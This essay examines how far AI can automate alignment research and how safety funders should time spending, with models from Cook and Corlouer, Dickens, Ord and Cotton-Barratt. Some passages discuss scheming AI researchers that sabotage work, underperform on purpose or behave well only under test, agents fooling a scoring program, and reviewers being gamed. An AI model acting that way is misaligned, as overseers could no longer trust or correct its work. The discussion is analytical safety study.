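AI systems now do a lot of AI research, though they are much better at some parts than others. The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

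Some of the improvement may have come from staff learning which tasks to delegate. Agents are also less likely to complete longer projects unaided. If a project has five tasks, each with a 46% chance of success, and failures are independent, the agents will complete all five unaided only about 2% of the time. In practice, a researcher notices a failure and steps in. In its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

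A small experiment gives firmer evidence that newer models help researchers more. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for training a model. They were randomly assigned to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a pilot on one engineering task, with a person directing the work and an obvious measure of success.

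Agents seem weaker at judging which research is worth doing. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI staff criticised their agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or low-quality work. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. That share may be small only because people rarely asked the agents to plan.

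In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to what the plan needs. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to a leading AI conference and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for computer chips, and web access. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would any submission.

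The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored their two papers two and one out of six and rejected both. The agents had started with ideas similar to the authors', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and finished with time to spare and more than half the money unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

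Two papers are a very small sample, and the authors knew that an AI had written what they were grading. But the scores were low enough that bias is unlikely to explain them, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in almost all the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the two questions. The experiment is also already out of date, which may matter more. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities involved were also becoming harder to measure.

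AI may be able to have original ideas. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model in October, with formal, computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI staff sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those ideas to people, but said that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

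A model can try thousands of proofs of a theorem because a proof checker rejects the invalid ones. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no equally reliable way to detect that an approach had failed. How well AI does at alignment research will therefore depend heavily on how much of that research can be reliably tested.

### Alignment work with a score

Some alignment work can be checked with a test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent worked on one failure at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the benchmark scores to decide what to try next.

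The agents' best methods significantly reduced the failures without much harm to the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

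This shows that AI can already do a useful part of alignment research, though not that it would beat a person who had spent a year on the problem, since eight hours isn't long to develop a training method. Chen and colleagues chose failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. They contrast these with problems that nobody has a good benchmark for, such as finding out what a model has learned but leaves out of its answers.

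Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) distinguishes experiments on alignment, conceptual research into what to aim for and how to measure it, and work to make a particular system more aligned. He thinks existing AI is best suited to experiments. Chen and colleagues' agents ran experiments and made particular models safer, but people had already done the conceptual research by deciding what counted as deception and writing tests for it.

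### Checking work that has no score

Carlsmith thinks conceptual research will be the hardest part to hand over, because people are bad at judging it. Physicists can test a theory with an experiment, and mathematicians can check a proof. Philosophers can only think about an argument and discuss it, and they often still disagree after centuries. A plan for controlling superintelligence may be just as hard to judge, since the decisive experiment would be to build the superintelligence.

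An AI doing alignment research could do great harm even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment that a new model is safe, which could lead a company to release a misaligned model. An AI trained to earn good ratings may learn to write what its reviewers like. It may also cheat on a test or produce work that the reviewers can't evaluate.

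Ordinary peer review is a weak defence. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI reviewers have limitations too, and *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns that a paper can seem sound even though nobody ran the experiments as described.

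People would also have very little time to check each result. In six months, a thousand people can do 500 researcher-years of checking. If the AI produces 25,000 researcher-years of work, they can check all of it only if checking takes at most 2% of the time a person would have needed to do the work. Checking can easily be that fast when a computer can check a proof or run a benchmark. But if an expert needs three days to properly review a paper that would have taken a person three months (about 65 working days) to write, checking takes nearly 5% of that time, and the company would need more than 2,000 reviewers.

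AI can help people check this research. In one method, known as debate, two AIs argue opposite sides while a person judges. Another method breaks a hard question into parts that people can answer. Carlsmith doubts that either would let a crowd of average online workers assess new research in string theory, and human experts might be in the same position when they read research far beyond their own.

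Researchers can test these methods before they need them. Carlsmith suggests leaving recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields would then try to reach those results with the model's help, using debate or some other method. Because the correct results are already known, researchers could tell that the method had failed if the physicists accepted false results as readily as true ones.

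Carlsmith would automate experimental research first, then use it to run a huge number of tests like this one to learn how to judge conceptual research. This is the most promising part of his plan, because AI is already good at experiments. But it means that two long stages of research have to happen one after the other. If the whole effort has six months, enough time for five rounds, learning how to judge conceptual work could easily take three, leaving two for the conceptual work itself.

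He takes some comfort in AI companies facing the same difficulty when they automate other research. They can't make a model good at biology without some way to recognise good biology, so they have a strong incentive to solve the problem. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* points out that companies can eventually judge more capable AI by how much money it earns, and can recover from a failed attempt. With alignment, the commenter says, they have only human judgement to rely on and may not get to try again. If that is right, AI will remain somewhat better at improving AI than at aligning it, however much is spent on automated alignment research.

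### Trusting the first automated researcher

Before the first AI starts doing alignment research, people must align it, with help from weaker AI, well enough to rely on its answers about how to align the next one. So leaving the research to AI reduces the alignment work that people must do themselves, but doesn't eliminate it.

People could rely on the quality of an AI's alignment research alone if they could check all of it. Otherwise they need to know something about the AI that did the work. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and partly because the suspect probably couldn't invent that much detail. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. A supervisor who is good at finding honest mistakes may also miss one that somebody has deliberately hidden.

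People can learn about the AI by seeing how it behaves on work they can still check. For example, if physics problems come in three levels of difficulty and people can mark only the first two, they can train a model on the first level and test whether it answers honestly on the second. Good results would give them some reason to trust it on the third. But this evidence is worthless if the model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goals and behaves well because it expects a test.

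A scheming AI assigned to alignment research could sabotage the work or do it less well than it is able to. Underperformance is harder to notice, because people who have never solved a problem don't know how quickly an AI should solve it. In 2025, Carlsmith thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming. He expected the first automated researchers to be built in much the same way if they came soon, and he saw no need for them to have long-term goals, since an AI can spend an afternoon on an experiment without having any.

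That is less reassuring for research projects that last weeks, where an AI has to pursue a goal through many setbacks. Evan Hubinger's worry about training AI over long periods applies directly to these projects. The agents in the July break-in were also trying to fool a scoring program. That isn't scheming in Carlsmith's sense, but the same behavior would be a serious problem in an AI doing research that people can't fully check.

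Mistakes can also accumulate from one model to the next. Suppose each new model has a 95% chance of being aligned if the model before it was. After ten generations, the chance that all are aligned is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The odds would be better if later models found and corrected earlier mistakes, but a misaligned model would have little reason to report the mistakes it found.

The companies don't claim to have solved this. OpenAI wrote in September that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems keep designing better ones). At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

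Even a trustworthy AI researcher may lack good training examples and expert feedback, because alignment is a young field with little excellent research and few experts. The company also has to assign computing power to alignment. If it runs 50,000 copies of the AI but uses 45,000 of them to make AI more capable, the other 5,000 will do 2,500 researcher-years of alignment research in six months, a quarter of what the thousand people could have done in ten years.

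### Which human work gains and loses value

Anyone who expects this plan to work has less reason to run experiments that an AI could soon repeat. A person who spends 2026 looking for a training method that lowers a model's sycophancy score is competing with agents that can try a method in half an hour. The work can still be worthwhile if a company needs the result for a model it is about to release, but it adds little to what will be known in 2028.

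Work that makes AI labour usable becomes more valuable, including testing methods such as debate, finding signs that a model is holding back, and collecting evidence about how models behave on tasks nobody can check. Writing good benchmarks also becomes more valuable, because agents can do a great deal with a benchmark once it exists.

Cotton-Barratt's model allows a rough comparison between doing more ordinary alignment research and making AI labour trustworthy. Suppose AI is so close that people will do only 1,000 researcher-years of alignment research before it arrives. With the same invented limits, their chance of success is 25% without the AI labour and 60% with it. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the AI labour will be good enough to trust. Another 1,000 researcher-years of ordinary research would then raise the overall chance of success by about 4 percentage points. Spending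 the same effort on making the AI labour trustworthy would do better if it raised that 50% chance to more than about 61%.

This assumes that work from an untrustworthy AI is useless but not harmful. If a company might release a dangerous model because of such work, it would be worth spending more to find out whether the AI can be trusted, and the company would sometimes have to refuse its help.

When AI seemed decades away, researchers could do very little of this. In 2014 nobody could test whether debate helps a person judge a language model's research, because no language model could do research. Theoretical work on such methods began in about 2018, and researchers can only now test many of them properly. So the plan supports Ord's advice to put off most specific research until the danger is closer, provided somebody notices when the useful period begins.

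Slow conceptual research keeps more of its value, even on a short timeline. An AI with six months may not have time to discover that the field has been asking the wrong question, and people who work that out beforehand would save it a round or two of research. Their papers would also help show an AI what good work looks like. Somebody must still be able to recognise a bad argument about alignment when an AI makes it persuasively, and that skill usually takes years of practice.

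## Building capacity or doing research now

People can start early on alignment by building capacity, which means training researchers, raising money or setting up organisations to make more research possible later. Direct work means research or policy work on the risk itself. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for capacity building, because money and trained people can move to whichever problem turns out to matter.

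### Why an early hour might be worth more

In his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord gave three reasons to put in effort early: course setting, self-improvement and growth.

Course setting means finding out that an effort is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it. Ord imagined a community that trains specialists in one danger when it should be training generalists. Noticing the mistake after two years instead of twenty would save the community eighteen years of wasted training. He considered his own essay an example of course setting.

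Self-improvement covers any lasting gain in skill or organisation that takes little effort to maintain. People usually go to university at the start of a career so that they have longer to use what they learn. Similarly, an organisation that learns to raise $1,000,000 a year instead of $10,000 gains more the sooner it learns. Ord also counted political influence as self-improvement, along with anything that makes a young movement less likely to collapse.

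Growth means using effort now to get more effort later. Investing money does this slowly. Ord thought movement building, or persuading people to give time or money to a cause, could grow by more than 10% a year until the most easily interested people had joined. He guessed that one early hour of it might produce a hundred hours of later work.

It is easy to invent a case that fits, even though the claim sounds extravagant. Suppose somebody spends 100 hours running a course, and it leads five students to each do a year of alignment research, or about 2,000 hours, that they would not otherwise have done. That is 10,000 hours of research, a hundred for each hour of organising. Organisers rarely know how many students would have done the research anyway, and if four of the five would have, the figure drops to twenty.

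Compound growth also needs time. At 20% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 25 years, which was roughly how long Ord thought was left in 2014. Two years at the same rate give an increase of 44%.

Ord found it plausible that early work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much as ordinary work. Combined with his low estimate of the value of early research on specific risks, this would make an hour of movement building in 2014 worth more than a hundred hours of such research. He therefore suggested that people put movement building and course setting first, then build flexible resources, and leave most specialist research until later. He also warned that a movement may lose its values or fall apart if it grows too fast.

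Ord has since given examples of growth from his own circle in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, which Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give to charity, has more than 10,000 members. Ord remembers these examples because they succeeded, so they show that such growth can happen but not how often.

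### Why a field needs some research

Recruiters need something to recruit people for. A commenter on Ord's 2014 essay argued that interesting research attracts people who want to do it, while talk about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord had similarly conceded that a movement would struggle to keep its members if it stayed abstract for long, but he saw this as a reason to do early research for the sake of growth rather than for its results.

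The same commenter thought that attempting research also shows people which problems to work on next, much as programmers learn from building a small trial version. Anthropic learned from such attempts that stopping AI from blackmailing people was a far easier problem than supervising AI on hard tasks.

Another commenter suggested that people who start early do a larger share of the work, because fewer others are working on the problem. Someone replied that early starters also take the easy discoveries and leave harder ones for everyone else, so the advantage cancels out. That is right if the total amount of work stays the same, but not if the early discoveries bring in people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

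Redwood Research shows how hard it can be to separate research from capacity. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Redwood was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the July break-in at Hugging Face. Redwood had started in 2021 with help from the charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. Nobody could have planned for that incident in 2021, but five years of research had given Redwood's staff the skills to investigate it. Ord's advice to put off specific research would have been bad for Redwood, although the danger was closer in 2021 than in 2014.

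### How large the field is

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. The estimates for 2022 were 300 on technical research and 100 on the rest. The total grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, although the number of technical researchers has grown by only 21% a year on average since 2010.

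These figures are rough because they come from a list of organisations. The list leaves out university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety group, and one such researcher thought the true number was much higher. The list also overcounts. It includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and a member of one Cambridge centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the risks in question.

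Money has grown much faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the online grant platform last updated on 1 November, estimates what each of the main charitable funders gives:

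| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

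Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because Manifund counts a wider set of grants. The rows add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and many of the figures are guesses. The totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

If a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing power (an invented figure), $1.85 billion would pay for 3,700 people for a year, more than three times as many as the field had in 2025. Some of the grants cover two or three years, so the real gap is smaller. It still supports Wei Dai's prediction, in his argument with Robin Hanson, that money would be easier to find than people who could use it.

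There are also too few people to give the money away. Manifund estimates that the funders in the table have about 140 staff in total working on AI safety. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new colleague would probably direct more than $30 million in grants in their first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

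One commenter doubted this, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. He asked why Coefficient Giving needed so many more staff when part-time advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund could pick such groups in a month or two. The grantmaker replied that some groups wanted money from other sources, some were waiting for a review, and some could spend more but not well enough to deserve priority. New staff would mostly look for gaps in the field and find people to start organisations that could fill them, which takes much longer than judging applications. The reply is convincing about new organisations but less convincing about the groups waiting for a review, since a quicker, rougher review might be better than leaving a good group short of money for a year.

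### Cook and Corlouer's model

Spending all the money for AI safety now would leave none for later, but any savings would be useless if AGI arrived next year. Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate the best balance in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder can buy research, buy influence over how people develop AI, or save.

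Research here includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models, so training people counts as research. Influence ranges from personal contacts inside an AI company to new laws. Let M be the funder's money, r the rate at which it grows, x yearly spending on research and y yearly spending on influence. A prime marks the rate of change per year:

M′ = rM − x − y.

Cook and Corlouer start with $4 billion. They let r fall from 20% to 8.5% over time, because the money available for such causes had been growing through new donors as well as investment. If R is the stock of research, then

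R′ = x^η · R^α − λR.

Here η controls how much extra spending helps, α controls whether existing research makes new research cheaper or more expensive, and λ is the rate at which old research loses its value. They guessed 0.3, 0 and 0.03, which gives

R′ = x^0.3 − 0.03R.

Doubling the yearly budget then produces only 23% more new research, since 2^0.3 is 1.23. A late rush is therefore very wasteful. With money in millions of dollars, spending $100 million a year for ten years produces 10 × 100^0.3, or about 40 units of research, before any of it goes out of date. If the funder instead saves the billion dollars until it doubles, then spends it all in the final year, it produces 2,000^0.3, or about 10 units.

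Influence (I) follows a similar equation with different values:

I′ = c(t) · y^η · I^α − λI.

Influence loses half its value in under three years, much faster than research does. But people who already have some influence find it easier to get more. The extra term c(t) represents competition. Cook and Corlouer guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much.

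Research and influence combine into preparedness, S:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight γ sets how much research matters compared with influence, and ρ sets how well one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, enough research can make up for having no influence. If ρ is far below zero, the scarcer of the two limits the outcome. Cook and Corlouer set ρ to 0.3 because they saw alignment as mainly a technical problem but thought nobody could solve it in practice without influencing AI developers.

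The chance of success if AGI arrives at time t is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance, and l sets how steep the curve is. In the medium-difficulty case, the chance was 10% in 2022 and l was 0.1. Another 10 units of preparedness would raise the chance from 10% to 23%. The same 10 units would raise it from 50% to 73%, but only from 90% to 96%. Extra work therefore helps most in the middle of the curve, and a funder near the bottom may want to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part.

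Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so the funder averages over the possible dates:

U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt.

Here p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t. The last term gives less weight to later success, because some other catastrophe might come first, and Cook and Corlouer set d at 2% a year. A computer then searches for the spending plan that maximizes U, though it doesn't always find it.

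### What the model recommends

The best plan depends heavily on the arrival date and on how hard safety is. These are the average shares of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030:

| | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium difficulty | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
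| Safety is hard | about 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

The bottom row contains ranges because Cook and Corlouer give different figures in different passages. They estimated that real funders were spending at most 3% a year, less than in any of the nine cases.

In the table, difficulty has opposite effects depending on how soon AGI arrives. If AGI is close and safety is hard, the funder has to spend quickly to get past the flat bottom of the curve at all. If AGI is decades away, a hard problem is a reason to save, because the funder can't yet afford to reach the steep part.

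Spending at the best rate improves the outcome less than these differences suggest. Cook and Corlouer compared each plan with spending 4% a year, half on research and half on influence. With medium difficulty, the best plan raised U by 39% if the median was 2030 and by 15% if it was 2040. When safety was hard and the median was 2050, it raised U by less than 2%. These are relative gains, so a 15% improvement would raise a 20% chance of success to 23%. Starting with ten times as much money mattered more, roughly doubling U from 0.32 to 0.67.

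They also tried adding a warning, after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. U rose by 36% with a six-month warning, during which the funder could spend 10% of the money, and by 56% with a one-year warning, during which it could spend 20%. The funder did better to spend more before the warning rather than save for it, probably because existing research and influence make last-minute work cheaper in the model. A real warning would probably be less useful, since nobody learned an arrival date from the July break-in.

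In November 2022, Cook and Corlouer added a test that varied nearly all the inputs at random. The best single spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the funder could use two rates, the best were about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are all above 3% but far below 35%, which is a good plan only for a funder who already knows that AGI is near and safety is hard.

A second version of the model more closely matches the choice between building capacity and doing direct work. A team has a stock of skills, people and trust that at first grows by 40% a year. It can use up some of this capacity on direct work, which soon goes out of date. With a median of 2040 or 2050, the team should use up no more than about 3% of its capacity a year at first. With a median of 2030, it should use up 5–10%.

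This result depends on how long direct work stays useful. In the second version, work done two years before AGI keeps only about 37% of its value, while capacity left to grow for those two years roughly doubles, so a team that knows the date does far better to wait. A method for testing one particular model may well go out of date that fast, but a sound concept or a mathematical proof may last longer. In the main version, research loses only 3% of its value a year. The case for building capacity first is therefore strongest for practical work that the next generation of models may make useless, and weakest for the slow conceptual research that Nate Soares thought most urgent.

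### Dickens's model

Michael Dickens built a simpler model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety*. A group of donors decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest. Nobody knows how much research is needed or when AGI will come. Everyone dies if AGI comes before the donors have paid for enough research. Otherwise, everyone survives and the donors can spend the remaining money on good things.

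The donors should save everything as long as AGI is very unlikely to arrive within the next decade. Once the median estimate for its arrival is within a few decades, they should spend about 3% of their money a year, and they should slow down if that date passes without AGI. If the median is a century away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year for the first decade.

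Dickens agrees with Cook and Corlouer that a closer date calls for faster spending, but recommends much lower rates. For a median eight years away, Cook and Corlouer recommend spending 25–35% a year, at least five times what Dickens recommends for ten years. A large part of the difference comes from how they treat leftover money. In Cook and Corlouer's model the funder has no other use for it, while in Dickens's model a good outcome is better if the donors still have money to spend. In an earlier draft Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the donors then spent much faster, in some conditions spending everything at once.

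The better assumption depends on what money will be worth after AGI. Dickens says AGI might change the economy so much that charitable savings become almost irrelevant, in which case the donors in his model would be saving far too much. But neither model includes the fact that money spent on AI safety could instead have bought malaria treatment this year.

Dickens's 5% is also less solid than it looks because it depends on the unit used to measure money. He values a good outcome by the logarithm of the money left and gives extinction a value of zero. The logarithm of 1 is also zero, so having one unit of money left is as bad as extinction. If the unit is a million dollars, spending half of a $4 billion fund is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by a little over 9%, say from 50% to 55%. If the unit is a billion dollars, the spending must double the chance.

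When asked how the model would apply to people's time, which was scarcer than money, Dickens tried an example in which the field had 1% of the labour it needed, capacity building increased that labour by 20% a year, and the median date was 2050. The best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. Ord's advice was similar but less extreme. Dickens wasn't sure he had modelled labour correctly, and a field that did no research for three decades would have trouble attracting anyone.

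### How far to trust the numbers

Cook and Corlouer's model has around 40 inputs, and most of them are guesses. Cook, who supplied them, wrote that he had thought about each for "at least five minutes" and "sometimes no more". The 35% figure is therefore a rough estimate. The general advice to spend faster when AGI is closer is more reliable, because it holds under large changes in the inputs and also follows from Dickens's model.

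The figures for a warning have a more basic problem, which is that they depend on the unit used for money. During a warning, η for research falls from 0.3 to 0.05, which is supposed to mean that extra money helps less. If spending is measured in millions of dollars, and the effect of existing research is ignored, $400 million a year produces 400^0.3 = 6.0 units a year normally and 400^0.05 = 1.3 during a warning. In billions, the same spending produces 0.4^0.3 = 0.76 normally and 0.4^0.05 = 0.96 during a warning, so it produces more during a warning. Cook and Corlouer used millions, which gives the ordering they intended, but the gains of 36% and 56% still depend partly on that choice.

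Savings in the model are also safer than they were in reality. Cook and Corlouer counted about $32 billion held by donors in effective altruism, the movement that supplied much of the money for AI safety. More than half of it was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, and his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed weeks after they published. The random test they added that month did let savings lose value. A commenter on Ord's essay had made the same point about movements in general, arguing that people should use what they have while they have it because the group may disband or its members may lose interest.

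Treating all donors as one funder is reasonable for working out what the whole field should do, but less useful to someone giving away $1 million. If Coefficient Giving is already spending quickly, a small donor may do more good by saving for gaps that appear later. If everyone else is saving, the same donor should probably spend now. Each donor's best plan depends on what the others will do, and they may all be waiting for one another.

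Cook and Corlouer expected the treatment of outside research to be their model's biggest weakness. Preparedness in the model rises only when the funder pays for it, although universities and AI companies also do safety research. Leaving outsiders out does no harm if they do very little of the research, but if they do most of it, the funder's timing hardly matters. In 2026 AI companies do a large share of alignment research and are trying to automate it, so this weakness has grown. Automation may also make saved money more useful, because a funder could spend it on AI researchers near the end. Cook and Corlouer suggested allowing for capable AI tools by raising the returns to research during the warning, but their main results don't include this adjustment.

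### What the models imply with closer dates

When Cook and Corlouer published, a 2030 median was eight years away, which is equivalent to a 2034 median in late 2026. Ord's median of 2038 is twelve years away, so it falls between their 2030 and 2040 cases. If safety is of medium difficulty, that suggests spending between 12% and 30% of the available money each year. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, less time is left than in any of the nine cases, and the funder would have little reason to save money past 2027 except in case the forecast is wrong.

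A funder doesn't need to settle that disagreement exactly. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared AI timelines with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder who was almost certain of the 2039 median and correctly switched to 2027 improved U by about 40%. But going from 40% to 60% confidence in one of the medians barely changed the best plan.

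It is hard to say whether funders are still spending too slowly, because nobody knows how much money there is. The $1.85 billion for 2026 would be 46% of the $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer started with. But Smith reports an estimate that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new charitable assets for all causes. If a tenth of that goes to AI safety, the available money is $37 billion and this year's spending is 5% of it. Donors who expect that much have a good reason to spend what they have now, since they will be able to replace it.

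Coefficient Giving has drawn a similar conclusion. It argues that money organisations receive today is worth more than money that arrives in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. In 2014, the prospect of better information and investment returns favoured giving later. Coefficient Giving recently approved a $10 million grant, twelve days after the first conversation, to an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The grant builds capacity by recruiting people who can already do difficult research instead of waiting for students to become researchers.

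The length of training now matters a great deal. Suppose a researcher has two years left and can either work alone or first train four people, each of whom will then be half as productive as she is. (The numbers are invented.) Working alone, she does two years of research. If the training takes six months, she and the four trainees do the equivalent of 4.5 years of her work in the remaining eighteen months. If it takes eighteen months, they do only 1.5, and she should have worked alone. The break-even point is sixteen months.

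With twelve years left, the same training is worth doing if it takes less than eight years, so even a doctorate could be short enough. In both cases the limit is two thirds of the time left. It would be lower if some of the trainees would have joined the field anyway, or if the work has steps that must be done in order and can't be divided among the trainees. A funder who expects AGI in two years can still build capacity, but mainly by moving experienced people into the field and giving existing teams more resources.

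## Which arrival dates to prepare for

People who work on alignment are rarely certain when powerful AI will arrive, so they have to choose which dates to prepare for. The likeliest date isn't always the best choice. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 gave AI that matches the top human experts a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. Under that forecast, someone who planned only for the next term, the likeliest one, would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

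A better rule is to multiply the probability of each date by the leverage of work aimed at it:

value of preparing for a date = probability × leverage.

Leverage is how much a given effort improves the outcome if AI arrives at a particular time. A project that helps only if AI arrives during the current term can be compared with an equally expensive one that helps only if AI arrives during the next. On Kokotajlo's figures, the first is worth more if its leverage is more than 35/28, or 1.25, times the second's.

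Preparing for an early arrival date can have high leverage because few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each of them matters more, but preparing for a late date can also have high leverage because a small effort now has time to grow. Two people with the same forecast can therefore recommend opposite plans if they disagree about which effect is larger.

### AI within twenty years or after

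In 2015, Cotton-Barratt compared preparing for AI that arrives within twenty years with preparing for AI that arrives in twenty to seventy years. He left out later dates because he thought present work would matter less by then.

Let S stand for the soon case and L for the later one. If p is the probability of a case and m is the chance that one extra unit of work solves the problem in that case, then the value of that unit is

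v = p × m.

To estimate m, he assumed that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total effort, as in his model of problems of unknown difficulty. The slope of a logarithm is proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that anyone does before the deadline. He also allowed for nearsightedness with a factor n, which measures how useful present work is compared with work done close to the deadline. So m is proportional to n/r, and

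v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

The last fraction has L on top because an extra unit is worth less when other people will do more. Cotton-Barratt left out a term for how uncertain the difficulty is. This term would change the answer by a factor of two at most, even if the difficulty of one problem might span six orders of magnitude and that of the other only three.

He then asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median for the ratio of probabilities was 0.22, which means that they gave early AI about an 18% chance if AI came within seventy years at all. Present work was 1.5 times as well aimed at early AI, and the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives

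0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

An extra hour spent preparing for early AI was therefore worth about three times as much, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

This assumes that work done now has no effect on how much other people do later, which Cotton-Barratt didn't believe. His second model goes to the opposite extreme. Work on each problem attracts more work, and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. Somebody who adds 1% to all the work done so far makes the total 1% higher from then on. Because success depends on the logarithm, that 1% adds the same chance of success whether the final total is a thousand researcher-years or a million. The deadline no longer matters. What counts is how large a share the extra unit is of the work already done, h, so

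v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S).

The median estimate was that people had already done three times as much work on the later problem as on the earlier one. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later problem was worth about one and a half times as much.

Cotton-Barratt thought the right answer was somewhere between those given by the models. The growth model overvalues preparing for late arrival dates, because no field grows exponentially for seventy years. It also implies that work for late dates is valuable mainly because it brings in other people, so he advised designing such work with recruitment in mind.

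The estimates behind the medians varied widely. Eight researchers estimated the ratio of probabilities, and their answers ran from 0.17 to 1.7, so at least one thought early AI was the more likely case. Five people estimated each of the other inputs, with answers from 0.5 to 3 for how well aimed the work was, 1.4 to 30 for total resources and 1 to 10 for past work. Combining all the lowest answers gives 0.12 in the direct model and 0.17 in the growth model, while combining all the highest gives 153 and 17. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt noted that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the result.

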